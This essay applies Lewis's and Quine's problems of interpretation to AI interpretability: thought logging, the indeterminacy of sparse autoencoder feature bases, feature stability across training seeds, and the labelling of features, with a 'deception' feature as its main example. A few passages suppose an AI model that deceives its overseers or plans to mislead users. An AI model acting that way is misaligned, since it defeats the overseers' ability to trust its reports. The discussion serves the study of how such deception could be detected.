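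The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* gives a version of Saul Kripke's invented function "quus" in which x quus y equals x + y if the sum is below 57, and equals 5 otherwise. So 20 quus 30 is 50, but 40 quus 30 is 5. Suppose Karl has never added numbers with a sum of 57 or more. Every addition he has done is then correct whether his word "plus" means addition or quus. We could test him by asking for 40 plus 30, but a rival interpreter can raise the threshold above any number Karl could ever calculate with. Then no answer Karl would give to a particular sum separates the two interpretations. Karl also accepts general laws, such as that adding never makes a whole number smaller. These laws count against quus, but the rival can reinterpret "smaller" too.

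Addition and quus fit Karl's use of "plus" equally well, but addition is more natural, because to define quus we need addition and also a switch at the threshold. "Plus" therefore means addition. Use still matters, because if Karl regularly answered 5 for sums above 57, and stood by his answers when we questioned them, quus would fit his use much better and could be the right interpretation despite its longer definition.

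The same constraint counts against the proxy functions of the previous section, which reassign the referents of all words at once. If "furry" applies to the proxies of furry things, the simplest description of what it picks out is "proxy of a furry thing". In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) used naturalness against Hilary Putnam's argument that it makes no sense to suppose that an empirically ideal theory might be false. If any referents will do as long as the theory comes out true, some assignment of referents will make almost any consistent theory true. Putnam could reply that "words refer to natural properties" is just another sentence, which we can reinterpret like the rest. Lewis answered that the referents themselves have to be natural, which is a different requirement from making a sentence about naturalness come out true.

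A harder objection is that naturalness may only reflect how humans classify things. The length of a definition depends on the vocabulary we start with. Let x quus* y equal 5 if the sum is below 57, and x + y otherwise. Someone who starts with quus and quus* has to define addition by cases, as x quus* y when that is at least 57 and x quus y otherwise, and so would count quus as the simpler meaning.

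Lewis would reply that one vocabulary is objectively more natural than the other. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, which argues against the usual reading of his view, lists other uses he makes of natural properties. Two things are perfect duplicates if they share their perfectly natural properties, and the laws of nature are the generalisations that are strongest and simplest to state in terms of natural properties. Electrons repelled one another before anyone had a concept of charge. This reply works well for charge but less well for deception. A definition of deception in terms of physics would be enormous, and some property that nobody cares about might resemble deception and have a shorter definition. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* discusses three ways to modify the account, including one it calls ["parochial eligibility"](). A parochial standard, meaning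 one that belongs to a particular group's point of view, could explain why our words refer to the things we care about. But adopting one would concede much of the objection, because a different group could have a different standard.

### Reasonable subjects and twisted interpretations

J. R. G. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, offers a reason why meaning should favour natural properties. He holds that the correct interpretation of a subject is the one that makes the subject most rational, given their evidence and dispositions to act. Rationality here requires more than coherence. A person who believes that the world beyond the horizon is made of cheese, and acts accordingly, may be coherent but is not responding well to the evidence.

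Williams imagines a twisted interpretation of a woman called Sally. It assigns the wrong referents to each of her concepts, but the errors cancel out, so each complete thought is true in the same possible situations as on the ordinary interpretation. Suppose Sally has watched several red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do. On the ordinary interpretation, she has generalised about redness, a property that could plausibly explain what she saw. On the twisted interpretation, she has generalised about a bizarre property that explains nothing. The twisted interpretation makes her a worse reasoner even though it leaves the truth values of her thoughts unchanged, so we should prefer the ordinary one. Naturalness then matters because charity requires us to see Sally as explaining things well, and good explanations use natural properties.

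Imogen Dickie objects with a case in which a demon knocks the balls about at whim with a tennis racquet. Redness explains nothing in this world either, so the ordinary interpretation no longer seems to make Sally more reasonable, yet she can surely still think about the ball in front of her. Williams replies that a good explanation need not be true. Sally reasons well from misleading data, and her conclusion about red balls is still the best explanation of what she has seen. Williams acknowledges that this reply requires redness to be the right kind of property for explanations even in a world where it explains nothing, and requires us to judge Sally's way of reasoning by how it performs in normal worlds.

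Reasonableness also helps rule out what Williams calls bubble interpretations. These give Sally's spatial words their usual referents inside a bubble containing the region she can perceive or affect, and deviant referents outside it. Williams doubts that we could rule them out by looking at causes and holding that a perceptual state represents whatever it has the function of responding to. The usual and deviant relations agree everywhere in the bubble, which can be large enough to include the surroundings of all Sally's ancestors, so a state that has the function of responding to one would probably have the function of responding to the other.

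### Computational interpretation and thought logging

Chalmers adapts Lewis's problem to AI. In what he calls computational interpretation, the task is to work out a computational system's propositional attitudes from facts about the system and its surroundings. For a neural network, these facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Unlike Lewis's problem, researchers can work on this one in practice, because they have access to the network's internals.

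The practical aim is thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes. In Chalmers's chess example, the log records the goal of winning, the judgment, with a credence of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and finally the move. A complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only active judgments or the most significant attitudes. The log could also link each attitude to the reasons for it and the mechanism behind it.

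The entries would have to come from a theory of what gives internal states their content, and no complete theory of this kind exists yet. Chalmers describes two main kinds of principle. According to information principles, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, and according to use principles, what it represents depends on its effects on later processing and behaviour. He expects a good theory to need both, because information principles work poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use principles often leave content indeterminate.

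*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, raises Quine's problem for this project. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint on interpretation, there may be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to record in a log. The log's contents would then depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either give up the view that attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns, or find constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

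Chalmers has some answers to this. Suppose one log of the chess system records the goal of winning, and a rival log records the goal of making whatever move a strong player would make. Both predict the queen move. But we can give the system a position in which strong players usually miss the winning move, or look for an internal state that tracks the chance of winning and change that state. The two logs lead us to expect different results from these tests, so this is ordinary underdetermination, which access to the system's internals helps with.

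Twisted interpretations are different because no experiment can tell them apart. But they change a thought log less, since they keep the truth conditions of every complete thought. Chalmers describes two views of propositions. On one, a proposition is the set of possible situations in which it is true, so the ordinary and twisted logs record the same propositions. On the other, propositions are built out of concepts, so the logs differ. The first kind of proposition would often be enough for an engineer who wants to know whether a system plans to delete a file, but not for a researcher who wants to know whether a particular feature stands for deception, because that question is about a part of the thought.

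The objection is strongest when rival interpretations fit all the evidence but differ in the truth conditions they give whole thoughts. The abstract gives no example of this, so it shows a risk rather than a failure. If such rivals exist, a log could be limited to what they share. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, considered this as one of two options for Karl. How much the log would still contain depends on how much the rivals differ.

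### Constraints for a network that may not think like us

Lewis drew his constraints from common sense about people. Of these, Rationalization probably transfers best to a neural network. Chalmers argues that any system with beliefs and desires has to act, at least roughly, in ways it believes will bring about what it desires, because this is part of what belief and desire are. But a language model's behaviour is mostly text, so we can't easily follow Lewis in working out the attitudes first and the meanings afterwards. A model that also runs programs and searches files gives us more behaviour from which to infer its attitudes.

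The principle of charity partly applies to AI models. We can treat a model's training data and current input as its evidence and ask what it would be reasonable to believe given that evidence. But it is an open question whether the model learns from evidence in roughly the way we do, and we have even less reason to assume that it shares our basic values.

Truthfulness and Manifestation are less reliable, since a model may be playing a character or continuing somebody else's text. Manifestation also has an exception for subjects with a reason to deceive. We need to know something about the model's beliefs and desires to tell whether the exception applies, so we can't rely on the model's statements to decide whether it is deceiving us. The Triangle Principle assumes that our language can express the subject's attitudes. Chalmers allows that our language may be unable to express some of an AI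 system's propositions, in which case a log would need new notation and might capture them imperfectly.

The choice of interpretation also depends on which systems we interpret together. In the postscripts, Lewis compares Karl to a defective pocket calculator. A state of the calculator's hardware counts as storing a number in register 17 because it does that in calculators of that model, even if it does something else in this one. Similarly, Karl's state can be a desire for fame because of its role in most members of his kind. A fine-tuned language model has no obvious kind. We could group it with exact copies, with the family of models derived from the same original, or with language models in general. If fine-tuning has changed what a "deception" feature does, the feature might still represent deception when we interpret the whole family, but not when we interpret the fine-tuned model alone.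 Lewis recognised that an unclear choice of kind is a further source of indeterminacy.

Williams explicitly allows for subjects built differently from us, including octopuses and future general AI. The space of possible interpretations for each thinker depends on its internal structure. If a creature thinks in sentence-like states, we interpret it by assigning meanings to the word-like parts, and if it thinks in maps, we assign contents to the maps. We then choose the interpretation in that space that makes the thinker most rational. This keeps us from imposing a human format on a network, but we must know what the network's parts are before we can interpret it. Naturalness raises the same problem, because the simplest vocabulary for describing a network may not be the one researchers try first, as with the Othello-playing model.

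## How far the model fixes the choice of feature basis

Someone interpreting a human speaker can start from the speaker's words, but an activation vector has no ready-made parts and can be written as a sum of features in infinitely many ways. If several of these ways are equally good, a label such as "deception" may depend on which one the analyst used.

### Reconstruction, sparsity and uniqueness

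Let D be a matrix whose columns are the directions in a dictionary, and let z be the list of feature activations for one token. If the dictionary rebuilds the activation vector h exactly, then h = Dz. Now take any invertible matrix M, which mixes the entries of a list in a way that another matrix, M⁻¹, can undo. Then:

h = Dz = (DM⁻¹)(Mz)

For any invertible matrix M, the dictionary DM⁻¹ with feature activations Mz rebuilds the activation vector h exactly as well as D with z. The same M works for every activation vector, so reconstruction alone gives us no reason to prefer one of these dictionaries, however many vectors we collect.

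Sparsity can favour one feature basis over another when both reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose activation space has two dimensions and every vector we record lies on one of the two axes, such as (3, 0) or (0, 2). If our two features point along the axes, each vector needs only one active feature. If we turn both features by 45 degrees, the activations for (3, 0) become 2.1 and −2.1, and those for (0, 2) become 1.4 and 1.4. Reconstruction is still perfect, but every vector now needs two active features, and the total size of the activations has risen by about 40%. An SAE's sparsity term penalizes this total, so it favours the original pair.

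We can list the features in another order, or double the length of a direction and halve its activation, without affecting sparsity. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that reordering and rescaling are the only changes of basis that preserve sparsity if every combination of up to k active features can occur, where k is smaller than the number of dimensions.

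The example works because the vectors lie on the axes. If most of them were like (3, 2), both pairs of features would need two active features per vector, but their activations would add up to 5 for the original pair and only 4.2 for the rotated one. The analyst would then have to decide whether "sparse" means fewer active features, which gives a tie, or lower total activation, which favours the rotated pair.

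Real dictionaries have more features than the space has dimensions, which adds another kind of freedom. If we add a diagonal feature to the two along the axes, we can rebuild (2, 2) from the original two or from the diagonal one alone. Hillar and Sommer give conditions under which a sparse description is still unique apart from order and scale. Suppose each vector in the data combines at most k directions from a dictionary. The main requirement, the spark condition, is that no two different combinations of at most k features produce the same vector. This holds when any 2k of the directions are linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. Given enough varied examples, any other dictionary of the same size that rebuilds the data exactly from at most k features at a time must be the original, reordered and rescaled.

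For randomly drawn examples, the theorem applies if there are k + 1 examples from every possible set of k features. With 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, that is more than 10¹⁸⁰ examples. Far fewer may be enough, and *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites much smaller requirements under stronger assumptions about the data.

SAEs of real language models don't meet the ideal conditions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a uniqueness result for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations for each token, but the result assumes zero reconstruction error. Agreement on the dictionary might not be enough either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder, there is another that reconstructs the data equally well but activates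 different features on some inputs. Two analysts could then agree on which direction is the deception feature and still disagree about whether it was active in a particular sentence. The paper also shows that the activations are nearly unique if features that occur together are distinct enough and reconstruction is good enough, so analysts can measure and reduce this risk.

### Is sparsity a fact about the model?

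Some facts about sparsity belong to the model. In the first example, the vectors lie on two lines whether or not anyone looks for lines. Similarly, a certain dictionary rebuilds a language model's activations to a certain accuracy with 64 active features, and this is a fact about the activations, since many other possible sets of activations would not allow it.

The features in a sparse description may not be the ones the network uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six separate features. A small SAE might find all six, and would then need two active features for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape. It needs only one active feature for the blue square, so its description is sparser,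 even though by assumption the network has six features.

Theorems about recovering the true features therefore need assumptions about those features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery when the true features are extremely sparse, so that hardly any two are active together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers cases where the number of features is unknown, and identifies the smallest set that would suffice. This method finds the true features if networks use the smallest set, but we can't check that assumption against the true features because we don't have them. As Nelson and colleagues point out, we can check whether separate training runs agree, which is necessary but not sufficient for recovering any true set.

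Sparsity thus plays much the same role here as naturalness does in Lewis's theory of meaning. It is a non-arbitrary way to rule out countless strange alternatives, but we still need a reason to think that the simplest description is the correct one.

### How a change of basis differs from a proxy function

The algebra resembles Quine's argument about reference. A proxy function changes what names refer to and makes a matching change to predicates, so every sentence keeps its truth value. Here, M changes the feature activations and M⁻¹ makes a matching change to the feature directions, so every activation vector stays the same. In both cases the changes cancel out, so checking more sentences or activation vectors will not reveal them.

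But a proxy function leaves the pattern of word use unchanged. "Flop" is still one name, used in the same sentences. Only its relation to things outside the language has changed, which is why Lewis had to appeal to the nature of those things. A change of basis, by contrast, alters a pattern we can observe. For example, it can turn one active feature into two. Where sparsity singles out a basis, we can only reorder and rescale the features, which matters no more than choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

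The comparison therefore makes the choice of basis seem less hopeless than the choice of referents. But even if everyone agreed on a unique basis, the algebra of activation vectors would not determine whether a direction in it represents deception or a proxy for deception.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

If SAEs found a network's own features, we might expect a large enough dictionary to contain all of them and an even larger one to add no new ones. Leask and colleagues tested this on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using eight SAEs with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They also compared two dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

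Their method, called stitching, inserts a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If reconstruction worsens, the feature overlaps with features already there, and the researchers can swap it in for those. The larger dictionary, with 1,536 features, had 657 with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary of 768, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete as well as coarser.

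Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the directions of a dictionary's 49,152 features to find out whether those features have parts. This "meta-SAE" broke each direction into about four of its own 2,304 features on average. It rebuilt a feature for Albert Einstein from features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so an Einstein feature may overlap with features for scientists and Germany without being just a sum of them.

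A larger dictionary also often divides one feature into several, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. The two dictionaries needn't conflict, since both can accurately describe the same activity at different levels of detail.

Absorption is more likely to mislead. A dictionary may have a general feature for words that start with L and another for "lion". Because the "lion" feature already encodes the initial L, the general feature may stay inactive on that word. An analyst who relied on the general feature's label would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the letter. The same could happen with a general deception feature and a narrower one for financial fraud.

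Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and should depend on the task. This seems right for the sizes they tested, but it doesn't follow that no correct set of features exists. They say they are uncertain whether one does, and they studied only two models and no very large dictionaries.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Training an SAE starts from random numbers set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, with the same text in the same order. They paired the features of one SAE with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions.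 They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case (1 means parallel directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these had good labels, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words. A convincing label therefore doesn't guarantee that a second training run would find the feature.

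These results don't yet show indeterminacy. Paulo and Belrose attribute them to a loss function with many local optima, solutions that no small change can improve. Two runs can end in different local optima even if one is better than the other, or if a third solution is better than both. The differences between seeds therefore show that training doesn't reliably find the best dictionary, but a unique best one may still exist.

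Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied seed dependence on a larger scale. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training helped only up to a point, and roughly 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

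The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and half as many features, and compared only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement is higher between smaller dictionaries.

The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run picks different directions within a shared subspace. To show how this can happen, they built an artificial example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions and put 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from any seed, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

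In this example, it is hard to recover the individual directions but not the plane. The result for GPT-2 is less clear-cut. Its unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, or more than 450 of 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. That is a real difference, but the shared region is still large. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that some unstable features may have other causes.

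Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that crowded features were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, as would follow if instability came from crowding many features into too small a space. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia 70M and measured crowding by a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, they could tell which was stable from crowding alone about 82% of the time, compared with 61% from how often each feature was active.

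Lim and colleagues compared when matched features were active, to check whether crowded features seem stable only because another SAE is bound to have something nearby. The best matches were active on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while for the second-best matches it was at most 0.03. Crowded features may be stable because crowded regions correspond to important subjects, for which every run needs many features. The stability of crowded features complicates the idea that unstable features are those squeezed into a small shared space, but doesn't refute it, because a feature can have close neighbours without lying in such a space.

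In the same experiments, the share of stable features depended heavily on the number of features active per token, which the analyst chooses. About 64% of features were stable with 64 active per token and 56% with 128, but only about 3% with 256. Most features in the dictionary with 256 active features were hardly ever active, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. Because the space has 512 dimensions, 256 is also the largest number of active features for which the spark condition can hold.

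### What an SAE design assumes about concepts

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains that each SAE design also builds in assumptions about how concepts are arranged. In a ReLU SAE, a feature is active when the activation vector lies on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept perfectly only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. A JumpReLU SAE, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, has the same limitation. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the most active features for each input. This suits concepts that differ in angle, but it works poorly when some concepts need more dimensions than others.

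Real models seem to violate both kinds of assumption. Some concepts differ in vector length rather than direction, so a flat boundary can't isolate them. The days of the week occupy two dimensions, while other concepts occupy only one. In experiments ranging from artificial data to real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs missed concepts that did not fit their assumptions. The SAE they then designed to allow for both complications found concepts that the others had missed.

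The designs also differ in how stable their features are. The table combines these assumptions with Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2, which come from SAEs with about 60 active features per token.

| Design | Assumption about concepts | Stable features | Unstable features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
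| JumpReLU | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | 62% | 3.4% | 88% |
| TopK | Concepts differ in angle and have the same number of dimensions | 52% | 9.8% | 89% |

The most stable design is the least accurate, so the model alone can't determine which design is best. We have to decide how much accuracy to give up for stability. Smaller design choices also affect the features. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, show that forcing the encoder and decoder to use the same directions makes features that occur together closer to perpendicular, while a freer encoder lets them overlap.

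All these designs treat a feature as a single direction, and some concepts may not have that form. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days, temperatures, ages and colours along curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. These shapes affect the model's output. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the output probabilities also changed gradually. Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that the shapes meet the strict mathematical definition.

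A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a curve with a few features that together span the space around it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. The SAEs in this study did some of both. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit and others carried information about the decade, but no single feature represented the year.

When a model represents concepts along a curve, different feature dictionaries can describe them almost equally well. For example, a model might represent hue as a point on a circle, with colours spread evenly around it. Six features could cover the circle, centred on red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. If we turn all six by 30 degrees, the new dictionary has a feature for orange but none for red. It rebuilds the data just as accurately and is just as sparse. More data or better training would not favour either dictionary. Bhalla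 and colleagues therefore expect different seeds to give different but equally valid dictionaries where concepts form such shapes.

The tie is a limited problem, because two analysts with different dictionaries can both recognise the circle and translate each other's features into positions on it. They disagree only if one insists that red is a basic part of the model's representation and the other says the same of orange. The circle is then a better candidate for what the model itself contributes, while the analyst supplies the division into six. Nobody has shown that deception also shades gradually into exaggeration, tact and fiction, but if it does, the boundaries of a "deception" feature could be similarly arbitrary.

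### The realist reply

A realist about features can accept all of this and still hold that networks have their own features, which SAEs recover imperfectly. On this view, the stable features are real and the unstable ones are mostly minor leftovers. The best evidence for this comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who compared the effects of removing stable and unstable features from the reconstruction. They removed four unstable features for each stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features made little difference to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's next-token prediction, while removing the stable ones did much more harm.

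Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Automatic descriptions mention word fragments for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and they mention phrases much more often for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, built new dictionaries from those that reappeared most often, and trained these dictionaries briefly. The new dictionaries reached nearly the usual accuracy, so in this case they avoided the trade-off between accuracy and stability.

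Similar features also recur in different models. Bricken and colleagues observed this in 2023, and Lim and colleagues cite later work that found similar sets of features across language models, especially in the middle layers. Some researchers go further and propose the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. But Lim and colleagues also report a 2026 reassessment in which most of the apparent overall convergence disappeared after calibration, though the models still matched in which items they represented as close to one another. This is better evidence for a common arrangement of similarities than for a common list of features.

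Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share an assumption. If ten analysts all use SAEs that require flat boundaries, they may agree because they all miss the same concepts. In a case Paulo and Belrose mention, another group had matched SAE features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection called Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from the collection's developers that every SAE in it had started from the same random seed, and they think the successful matching probably depended on this.

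The 96 SAEs on GPT-2 had different seeds, but they shared a design, dictionary size and sparsity level, and were trained on the same data in the same order. The standard for a match was also generous, since a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees between two directions. That is far closer than chance, because random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular, but "the same feature" can still be a noticeably different direction in another run.

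Shared assumptions cannot fully explain the agreement, however. When Gerasimov and colleagues applied the same method to a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although automatic labels for a random model's features can still look plausible. If the SAE's design alone produced the agreement, it should have appeared there too, so the stable features depend on something that GPT-2 learned. This is strong evidence against the view that the analyst invents the features, but it doesn't show that they are the units in which the model computes. A different design might find another stable set in the same model.

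A better test is to compare methods that make different assumptions. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose features respond to curved regions of activation space, and varied the shapes these regions could take. The autoencoders recovered the same subspace but different dictionaries. We should partly expect them to agree on the subspace, since any autoencoder that works well has to cover the directions in which the activations vary. Still, the result fits the evidence that groups of features reappear across random seeds more reliably than their individual members.

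The realist's case is thus good for many features but weak for complete dictionaries. It also relies on averages over ordinary text. A feature that is active only when a model plans to mislead a user could have almost no effect on average prediction error, even though a safety researcher would want to find it. The deception feature in Claude 3 Sonnet comes from a dictionary of about 34 million features, far larger than any in these tests. Larger dictionaries agree less across seeds, but this one came from a ReLU SAE, which is the more stable type. We could learn whether the feature reappears only by retraining the SAE with other seeds.

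### Parts of a vector and parts of a meaning

Even if a dictionary were unique, stable and accurate, and its features added up to the activation vector, those features might not be the components of what the model represents. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that inferring one from the other confuses parts of a vector with parts of a meaning.

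If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten equal vertical strips, many strips would be identical, and we could rebuild many different words by combining the same strips in different ways. Words that share a strip have something in common, but it comes from the font, the format and where we cut, not from what the words mean. Similarly, we can rebuild activation vectors from a stock of features without having found any parts of their meaning.

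The comparison is unfair to SAEs in one respect, because many SAE features respond to a recognisable subject, while a strip of paper would turn up in words with unrelated meanings. Grindrod accepts this as some evidence that the features correspond to parts of meaning. But that evidence comes from what the features respond to, and accurate reconstruction does not strengthen it.

He also examines the features themselves, using the phrase "growing grim about the mouth" from the opening of *Moby-Dick*. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, four features contribute noticeably at the word "growing". One responds to forms of "grow", one to words ending in "-ing", one to words that come before "me" or "myself", and one to verbs that involve the body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence quite well. But the first feature supplies nearly all of the word's meaning,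 and the others mostly concern grammar and context, so the four don't break that meaning down into simpler ones in the way that "bachelor" breaks down into "unmarried" and "man".

The features in larger dictionaries are less like simple building blocks. In a random sample of features from Gemma 2 2B, Grindrod found one for roofing materials, one for air conditioning and one for video compression standards. A dictionary with tens of millions of features has far more of them than the language has words, so it can have a single feature for a complex meaning instead of combining simpler ones.

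This is an objection to treating features as the parts from which meanings are built, but a feature might represent something without being such a part. For example, the feature for roofing materials could represent roofing materials even if it is not a component of the meaning of "roof". To find out whether it represents them, we have to look at when it is active and what it does in the model.

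## How a word is attached to a feature

Suppose we accept one dictionary and pick a feature from it. We have the feature's direction and a record of how active it is on each piece of text, but no name for it. An analyst proposes a name based on the passages where the feature is most active, then checks how well the name predicts the feature's activity on other passages.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical automated version. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, up to 15 of the passages on which the feature was most active and asked for a short description. They then gave a second instance of GPT-4o-mini the description and 100 test passages, 50 on which the feature was active and 50 random ones on which it was inactive. The second instance had to judge from the description alone which passages would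 activate the feature. The feature's score is the share of passages it judged correctly, and guessing would score about 0.5.

A high score means the description picks out the right passages from these 100. Any other description that picks out the same passages gets the same score.

### Rival labels with the same score

Suppose a feature is active on the first two passages below and inactive on the next two. One analyst labels it "deception" and another "false statements".

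| Passage | Feature | Expected if "deception" | Expected if "false statements" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dealer winds back a car's odometer and tells the buyer the reading is genuine | active | active | active |
| A man who spent the night at a casino tells his wife he was at work | active | active | active |
| A recipe for onion soup | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| A report on a football match | inactive | inactive | inactive |
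| A teacher sincerely tells the class that Sydney is the capital of Australia | not tested | inactive | active |
| A clerk leaves a coat on a chair so that colleagues think he is still in the office | not tested | active | inactive |

Both labels fit every passage tested so far. Passages containing honest mistakes or wordless tricks would distinguish them, but random text contains few of either, so testing on more of it would help very little. An analyst has to think of the rival label first and then write passages that fit only one of the two.

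Suppose the feature is inactive for the teacher and active for the coat. This rules out the label "false statements", but it leaves "what a typical reader would recognise as deception" and, if every passage was in English, "deception in English". We can test the English label by translating the passages. The label about readers is harder to test, because we would need a deception that typical readers miss, and the analyst may miss it too.

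*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a simple classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. The researchers made it bad on purpose, to see whether people would notice. They trained it on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed people ten of its predictions, including a wolf without snow labeled as a husky and a husky in snow labeled as a wolf. More than a third of the people trusted the classifier, and slightly less than half mentioned snow as something it might be using.

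In the 20 training photographs, "wolf" and "snow" apply to exactly the same pictures. A picture of a wolf on grass would separate them. A husky on pale sand would separate "snow" from "light background", and a picture with snowy mountains at the top would separate "light at the bottom" from "light anywhere". Each new picture can rule out some of the remaining descriptions.

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares the classifier to Quine's linguist puzzling over "gavagai", and finds it unsurprising that "wolf" designates snow for such a system. The comparison fits the training stage, when the classifier has only its examples. But a photograph can show a wolf without snow, whereas a rabbit never appears without its undetached parts. The wolf case is therefore ordinary underdetermination, which a simple test resolves.

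### Labels that fail further tests

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a similar mistake in the label of a Llama 3.1 8B feature. An automated system had labelled the feature "references to coffee", but it was active on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop", so it seems to respond to the letters "coff". Coffee comes up much more often than coffins, so the labelling model had probably seen few or no examples that mentioned coffins. A feature labelled with the word "Morocco" also responded to other words containing "mor", and one labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" responded to exposure in photography.

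Other labels were more accurate. A different coffee feature, from a middle layer, responded to coffee and espresso in English, German and Japanese, though not to some specialist terms such as "portafilter". Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to warn against generalising from successes, so we can't use the examples to estimate how common mislabelling is.

A feature can also be inactive on passages that fit its label. Standard scoring rarely reveals this, because the inactive test passages are random text and few of them are about the feature's supposed subject. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, therefore had a language model read 15 passages that activated a feature and write 10 new ones like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it is active. This method doesn't use the label, so a badly worded label can't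 explain a low result.

They applied it to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor passages do not seem to explain these failures. People rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its original examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

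Only about 6% of these well-labelled features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. But Tian and colleagues had excluded features that were rarely active and features that did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples, which removed about four fifths of the original sample. The share could be higher among rarely active features, and a feature for a particular kind of deception might well be one of them. They also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. If a "deception" feature misses half of all deceptions, its label could still be accurate for the cases where it is active, but its inactivity would not be a reliable sign of honesty.

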